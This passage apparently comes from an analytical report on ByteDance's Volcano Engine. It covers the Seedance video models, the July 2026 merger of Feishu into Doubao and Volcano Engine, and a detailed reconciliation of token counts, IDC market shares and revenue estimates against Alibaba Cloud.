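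In China, Volcano Engine limited the model to ByteDance's own products and some partners until April. Tan told Cheng that copyright protection was the main reason for the delay, and the studios' complaints make this easier to believe. Tan did not explain how the safeguards worked, so it is hard to judge whether they would satisfy the studios. The reported suspension does not seem to have kept Seedance out of foreign markets for long, since Tan said in June that those markets already accounted for almost half of its business.

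Tan argued that the best sign of a model's usefulness is a change in how people use it, and pointed to Seedance's shift to weekday use. That shift is better evidence than a demonstration, and it is consistent with professionals adopting the model. But Volcano Engine gave contract customers priority during the shortage, which would have moved use towards weekdays even if hobbyists were just as keen.

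Many of the early professional customers made short dramas and animated comics for phones. Volcano Engine's salespeople told Hu that these customers were relatively easy to win but limited in number. Tan described short drama as possibly a "small" use in the long run. Volcano Engine now wants to sell Seedance to advertisers, manufacturers, and developers of robots and self-driving cars. These developers can use it to generate training footage of rare accidents or extreme weather. Advertising may be difficult, since some content and e-commerce firms told Hu that per-second charges, on top of the cost of placing ads, could leave them without a profit.

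Volcano Engine previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June and expected to release it in early July, but ByteDance did not release it until 31 July, as National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *字节跳动推出Seedance 2.5模型* (2026). It makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit. It also gives film-makers more control, because they can supply up to 50 reference images, videos and sounds and change one part of a clip without altering the rest.

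One new Seedance feature, which can turn a rough 3D layout into a finished shot, came from a film director who was already a customer. Science-fiction productions often start with such a layout, called a "blockout", to show where the characters stand and how a scene unfolds. In a hands-on test, TMTPost's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* found the new model's clips longer and steadier but still weak on detail.

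ByteDance planned a faster release for business customers this time. The day before the launch, DoNews' list *Seedance2.5* reported that access was expected through Volcano Ark after about a week and through Pika and other overseas platforms immediately. In October Volcano Engine added a 4K version and let some film companies try it. They can make cheap, low-resolution drafts and produce only the final version in 4K.

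### The reorganisation of July 2026

Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, opened the June conference by calling progress in AI the company's most important task. Liang said ByteDance was concentrating on improving its models, and that Volcano Engine's model access was therefore becoming a basic business of the company, according to Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026), in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合*. Five weeks later, ByteDance reorganised three of its businesses along those lines.

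On 30 July ByteDance divided Feishu between Doubao and Volcano Engine. Feishu's product team joined the Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, and Feishu's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao. Feishu's marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined their Volcano Engine counterparts in a new "Creativity Service Platform" under Tan, as Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) reported in *字节跳动To B战略升级*. Tan's organisation now sells model access and office software.

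ByteDance said the merged sales organisation would better serve companies' AI needs. The customers already overlapped, since more than nine in ten of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter of 2026 had also bought its AI products. The products were also converging. Feishu's developers had done much of the work on a business edition of Doubao, which some Feishu customers were testing. This edition can answer questions from a company's own documents and work inside Feishu's chats, spreadsheets and meetings, with controls on who can see what.

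Tan had given Cheng another reason in June, without mentioning Feishu. Tan said many Chinese companies find it hard to use a model directly because they need software to connect it to their work, and China's business software industry is relatively weak. Feishu could provide some of that software, and customers who keep their documents in it would have one more reason to stay.

Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *字节重大调整，豆包和火山吃下了飞书* (2026), argued more harshly that ByteDance had demoted Feishu and broken it up, and guessed that Feishu's managers were unhappy. The first claim is a fair description of the organisation. Feishu had been one of the six units whose leaders reported directly to Liang after the 2021 reorganisation, and it has now lost both its independent product leadership and its own sales force. But this doesn't mean ByteDance is winding the product down. The company said Feishu's existing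 products and services would stay the same, and Wallstreetcn expected Feishu to become the place where office workers use Doubao.

Liang defended the change at a Feishu event on 15 September, saying that now that agents were becoming usable, they had to be closely integrated with AI models and collaboration software. ByteDance would put more resources into the enterprise market, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. The article gives no budget, so it is unclear how the money will be divided between Feishu and models or computing.

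Investors had been speculating that ByteDance might list Volcano Engine separately on a stock exchange. Tan denied this on 23 June, saying that "as far as I know" there were currently no such plans, according to the unsigned article *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1 as Token Usage*. He did not rule out a later listing. The July reorganisation made a separate listing harder, because Tan's sales staff now also sell office software that another part of ByteDance develops.

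## How large the business is, and why the figures disagree

ByteDance does not publish Volcano Engine's revenue, so outsiders rely on the token counts that ByteDance announces every few months, the market shares that IDC calculates, and revenue figures in the press, often without a named source. Some of these figures differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they measure different things.

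### Daily token volume

The figure ByteDance announces most often is the average number of tokens its Doubao models process per day. Li Yutong's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026) reports that it rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to over 180 trillion in June 2026. Guangzhui Intelligence was still using the June figure on 30 November.

| Date | Doubao tokens per day | Customers |
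|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | |
| June 2025 | Under 18 trillion (implied by later growth figures) | |
| October 2025 | Over 30 trillion | |
| December 2025 | 50 to 60 trillion (estimate) | 100 companies above a trillion tokens |
| March 2026 | Just over 100 trillion | |
| 2 April 2026 | Over 120 trillion | |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion | Over 200 companies above a trillion tokens; over 1.1 million businesses and individual developers in all |

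According to Cheng, the June 2026 figure of 180 trillion was 50% higher than at the end of 2025, which would put December at 120 trillion. That is almost certainly a mistake. The volume would have had to quadruple between October and December and then shrink, because press reports in March put it just past 100 trillion. Li's newspaper reported 120 trillion on 2 April, and a 50% rise from there gives exactly 180 trillion. Cheng's next sentence compares the number of large customers with December, so the two starting dates may have been mixed up. If the volume grew at a steady rate from October to March, it was between 50 and 60 trillion at the end of 2025 and had more than tripled by June.

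The customer counts are also hard to interpret. Cheng said the 200 large customers had used a trillion tokens cumulatively, while Securities Times said they used a trillion a year. A cumulative count would still include customers that had since left. A trillion tokens of text input cost only RMB 800,000 at the 2024 price. Ji's figure of 1.1 million businesses and developers does not separate regular customers from people who tried the service once.

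### What IDC leaves out

IDC's count for the whole country looks impossibly small next to ByteDance's. Nan Shan (南山, 2026), in *报告称中国MaaS市场暴增近9倍*, reported that all of China's model-access providers together handled 2,857.9 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026. At 180 trillion a day, Doubao would process that many in 16 days. Doubao processed fewer tokens a day in January than in June, but even if it averaged 100 trillion a day over the half-year, which is probably too low, it processed about 18,000 trillion, or six times IDC's total for all providers.

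The figures disagree mostly because their definitions differ. Yanxia Lu, a research director at IDC, set out the definitions alongside the firm's 2025 data. IDC counts the tokens that businesses use when they call a model through a public cloud's model-access platform. ByteDance's figure also includes use by its own apps. IDC's revenue figure is what businesses paid for this public cloud service, excluding private installations.

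IDC put the whole Chinese market at 9.6 trillion tokens a day at the end of December 2025, and Volcano Engine's share for the year was 49.5%. Its business customers in China were therefore using roughly 5 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of Doubao's estimated volume.

ByteDance's own apps probably made up most of the other nine-tenths, but not all of it. IDC's figures are for China, so they may omit Volcano Engine's foreign customers, and the definition mentions businesses, so they may also omit some individual developers. IDC may also have changed its method since. Huanqiu's (环球网) *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%* gave IDC's revenue total for the first half of 2025 as RMB 1.29 billion, but the 889.4% growth rate IDC published a year later implies RMB 1.07 billion. The token count seems not to have changed, since Yicai Global (2025) gave 536.7 trillion for the same half-year,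 which fits the later growth rate exactly.

A heavily used app can earn very little. Phoenix Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) relayed a report that more than 200 million people used the Doubao app each day, yet it earned less than RMB 1 million a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is at most about RMB 180 million in half a year. Like ByteDance, Tencent uses a very large number of tokens in its own products. Its office assistant WorkBuddy now uses over 100 trillion a day, according to Guangzhui Intelligence, while the entire market measured by IDC averaged about 16 trillion a day in the first half of 2026.

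The Chinese government's count covers much more than IDC's, but its rapid growth is hard to explain. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) reported an official national total of over 140 trillion tokens a day in March. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported over 500 trillion in June. If both totals include all of Doubao's use, all other use rose from about 40 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in three months. WorkBuddy and similar agents could explain part of that increase, but officials may also have started counting more kinds of use.

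IDC's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Lu expected the market IDC measures to use 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and bring in RMB 18.6 billion. By the end of June, it had brought in 57% of the forecast revenue but used only 7% of the forecast tokens. To meet the token forecast, usage would have to average more than 200 trillion tokens a day for the rest of the year.

### Two first places from one report

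On 29 October 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced that it was number one, citing the same IDC report. Volcano Engine had 45.1% of all revenue from model access in the first half of the year, and Alibaba had 25.2%. Alibaba had 46.6% of the revenue from language models, followed by the start-up Zhipu with 10.6% and Volcano Engine with 10.2%.

Alibaba and Volcano Engine had also put rival claims on airport billboards in Beijing and Shanghai in September 2025, according to AIX Caijing's (AIX财经) *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026). That time, Alibaba cited the research firm Omdia on the AI cloud market, and Volcano Engine cited IDC on model access. In the latest dispute, both companies cited the same research firm.

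Both claims are correct, and IDC's published percentages are enough to show why. The whole market was worth RMB 10.63 billion. Language models brought in 47.0% of that, or RMB 5.0 billion. Multiplying each company's share by the size of the market it applies to gives these estimates:

| RMB billion, first half of 2026 | All model access | Language models | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 10.63 | 5.00 | 5.63 |
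| Volcano Engine | 4.79 | 0.51 | 4.28 |
| Alibaba | 2.68 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| Zhipu | 0.53 | 0.53 | About 0 |

Zhipu's market shares suggest that the language part is included in the RMB 10.63 billion total. Zhipu sells mainly language models, and its 10.6% of the language part comes to the same amount as its 5.0% of the total.

Even without the 47% figure, language models can have brought Volcano Engine at most RMB 0.66 billion, or 14% of its model revenue. If the language part of the market was worth RMB L billion, Volcano Engine's 10.2% share of it was 0.102L, and its other model sales were 4.79 − 0.102L. Those sales could not exceed the rest of the market, 10.63 − L, so L was at most about 6.5. The published split puts language models at about 11% of Volcano Engine's model revenue.

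This fits Tan's remark that Seedance supplied more than half of model revenue. By IDC's count, video generation was 32.7% of the market, or about RMB 3.5 billion, so Seedance cannot have supplied more than 73% of Volcano Engine's revenue in that count. The actual share must have been lower, because Volcano Engine had competitors in video. TMTPost reported that one of them, Kling, took in over RMB 1.5 billion in the same half-year, though that figure includes sales outside IDC's definition.

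At least RMB 0.8 billion of Volcano Engine's revenue must then have come from models that IDC counts as neither language nor video, such as image and speech models. It is unclear where IDC puts a general model that also reads images, such as Doubao 2.1. If some of Doubao's revenue went into the "other" category, the 10.2% understates how well Doubao sells. This might also explain why Tan called the language-model side "substantial" when the figures put it at only a ninth of the total.

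Volcano Engine has the better claim to lead the current market, since its figure covers the whole market. Its lead has also grown since a year earlier, when it had 37.5% and Alibaba had 21.0%. But the lead depends heavily on expensive video tokens. Alibaba argues that most companies' everyday work is answering questions, writing code and running agents, all of which run mainly on text. Tan more or less agrees. He told Cheng that language models would be the larger market in the long run and that he hoped they would become a bigger part of his sales.

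IDC also changed its headline measure between the two disputes. It ranked providers by tokens in 2025 and by revenue in October 2026. TMTPost attributed the change to the rise of expensive video.

### Revenue, targets and the USD 4 billion figure

Published revenue figures are scarce, and several of the numbers in circulation are targets. Some also cover all of Volcano Engine, while others cover only its model business.

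| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | Volcano Engine, actual revenue | ByteDance published none | |
| 2024 | Volcano Engine, target | RMB 12 billion | Press report |
| 2025 | Volcano Engine, target | RMB 25 billion | Press report |
| 2025 | Model access in China | Over RMB 1.2 billion | Estimate from IDC data |
| First half of 2026 | Model access in China | RMB 4.8 billion | Estimate from IDC data |
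| 2026 | Model access, target | RMB 10 billion, raised to 15 billion in April and again by October | Press reports |
| July 2026 | ByteDance's "large-model business", annualised | USD 4 billion | Press report |

Going by the two rows for 2025, model access in China supplied about a twentieth of Volcano Engine's revenue if the business met its overall target of RMB 25 billion. Most of the rest would have come from renting out processors and from other cloud services. A year's growth changed this a good deal, but the 2024 and 2025 targets are a poor guide to how much customers were paying for Doubao.

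The company has confirmed very little. Tan told Cheng that Volcano Engine had raised its 2026 target and would certainly meet the original one, but would not confirm the RMB 15 billion figure. Tan has also denied press figures for Seedance's revenue. One headline this year claimed revenue of more than RMB 1 billion in a single month and credited Seedance 2.0. That is plausible for the model business as a whole, since the IDC data imply an average of RMB 0.8 billion a month in the first half, with sales rising. It would be high for Seedance alone, because it exceeds that average for the whole model business.

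The figure of USD 4 billion in annualised revenue comes from Li Yutong's report on the July reorganisation, which gave no named source for it. It is July's average consumption scaled up to a year. At about RMB 6.8 to the dollar, it comes to RMB 27 billion a year, or RMB 2.3 billion a month, nearly three times the monthly average for the first half.

Growth could explain most of the difference. Subtracting IDC's estimate for the first half of 2025 from the full-year figure gives Volcano Engine model revenue of at least RMB 0.8 billion in the second half. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was up to six times as much, which implies growth of about a third every month. If sales kept growing at that rate, monthly sales reached RMB 2 billion in July, equivalent to USD 3.5 billion a year. This estimate is on the high side, because daily token volume rose by only half between early April and late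 June. But Seedance 2.0 did not go on general sale until April, so much of the half-year's revenue probably came near the end.

Including foreign sales would account for the rest of the gap. Almost half of Seedance's business was abroad, so its foreign sales made up about a quarter of all model revenue. If IDC's figures for China omit them, the true first-half revenue was about a third higher than RMB 4.8 billion. Raising the July estimate by a third gives more than USD 4 billion a year. The term "large-model business" might also cover subscriptions to ByteDance's apps, or usage might be valued at list prices before discounts, but neither is needed to reach the figure.

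The USD 4 billion figure is believable as an annualized rate for July, but it is not revenue for 2026. If sales stayed at July's level through December, the total for the year would be about RMB 18 billion. This is above the RMB 15 billion target, which is consistent with Volcano Engine raising the target again.

### Beside Alibaba, and in cars

Alibaba's cloud segment had revenue of RMB 61 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). That is about nine times what ByteDance's model business would bring in per quarter at its July rate, which is about RMB 6.8 billion.

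That comparison somewhat favors Alibaba, whose segment includes the chip-maker T-Head and sales to Alibaba's other businesses. According to Guangzhui Intelligence, outside customers paid RMB 47 billion of the total, and AI-related products brought in RMB 17.9 billion, much of it from renting out computing power. The ByteDance figure leaves out Volcano Engine's ordinary cloud sales, which nobody outside the company can measure.

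ByteDance seems to be ahead of Alibaba on models alone. Alibaba said that its model and application services had passed an annualised RMB 16 billion in August, according to TMTPost, against ByteDance's RMB 27 billion in July. Alibaba's figure includes software subscriptions, so its sales of model access are smaller. Model access also matters much less to Alibaba than to ByteDance. IDC estimated that it brought Alibaba RMB 2.7 billion in the first half, about an eighth of the company's AI-related revenue. Alibaba led a broader ranking of AI cloud services by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, with 42% of a market estimated at RMB 58 billion for the half-year, and Volcano Engine came second.

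The two companies also rank first in different car-industry markets. Xiangxianzhi's (象先志) *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026) compared two IDC rankings for the first half of 2026. Alibaba had 45.1% of the market for public cloud infrastructure that carmakers rent, for instance to train self-driving systems. Volcano Engine had 45% of the market for "AI cockpit" services, the software and models behind in-car assistants. The infrastructure market was much larger, at RMB 8.34 billion compared with RMB 0.71 billion for cockpit services.

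ByteDance told Gasgoo, in *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026), that Doubao was in more than 7 million vehicles from 50 brands. Volcano Engine ranked first in the cockpit market, but its 45% share was worth only about RMB 0.32 billion in half a year. It ranked second in car infrastructure, where it and Alibaba together had over 60% of the market. This implies a share of at least 15% for Volcano Engine, or more than RMB 1.2 billion, about four times its cockpit revenue.
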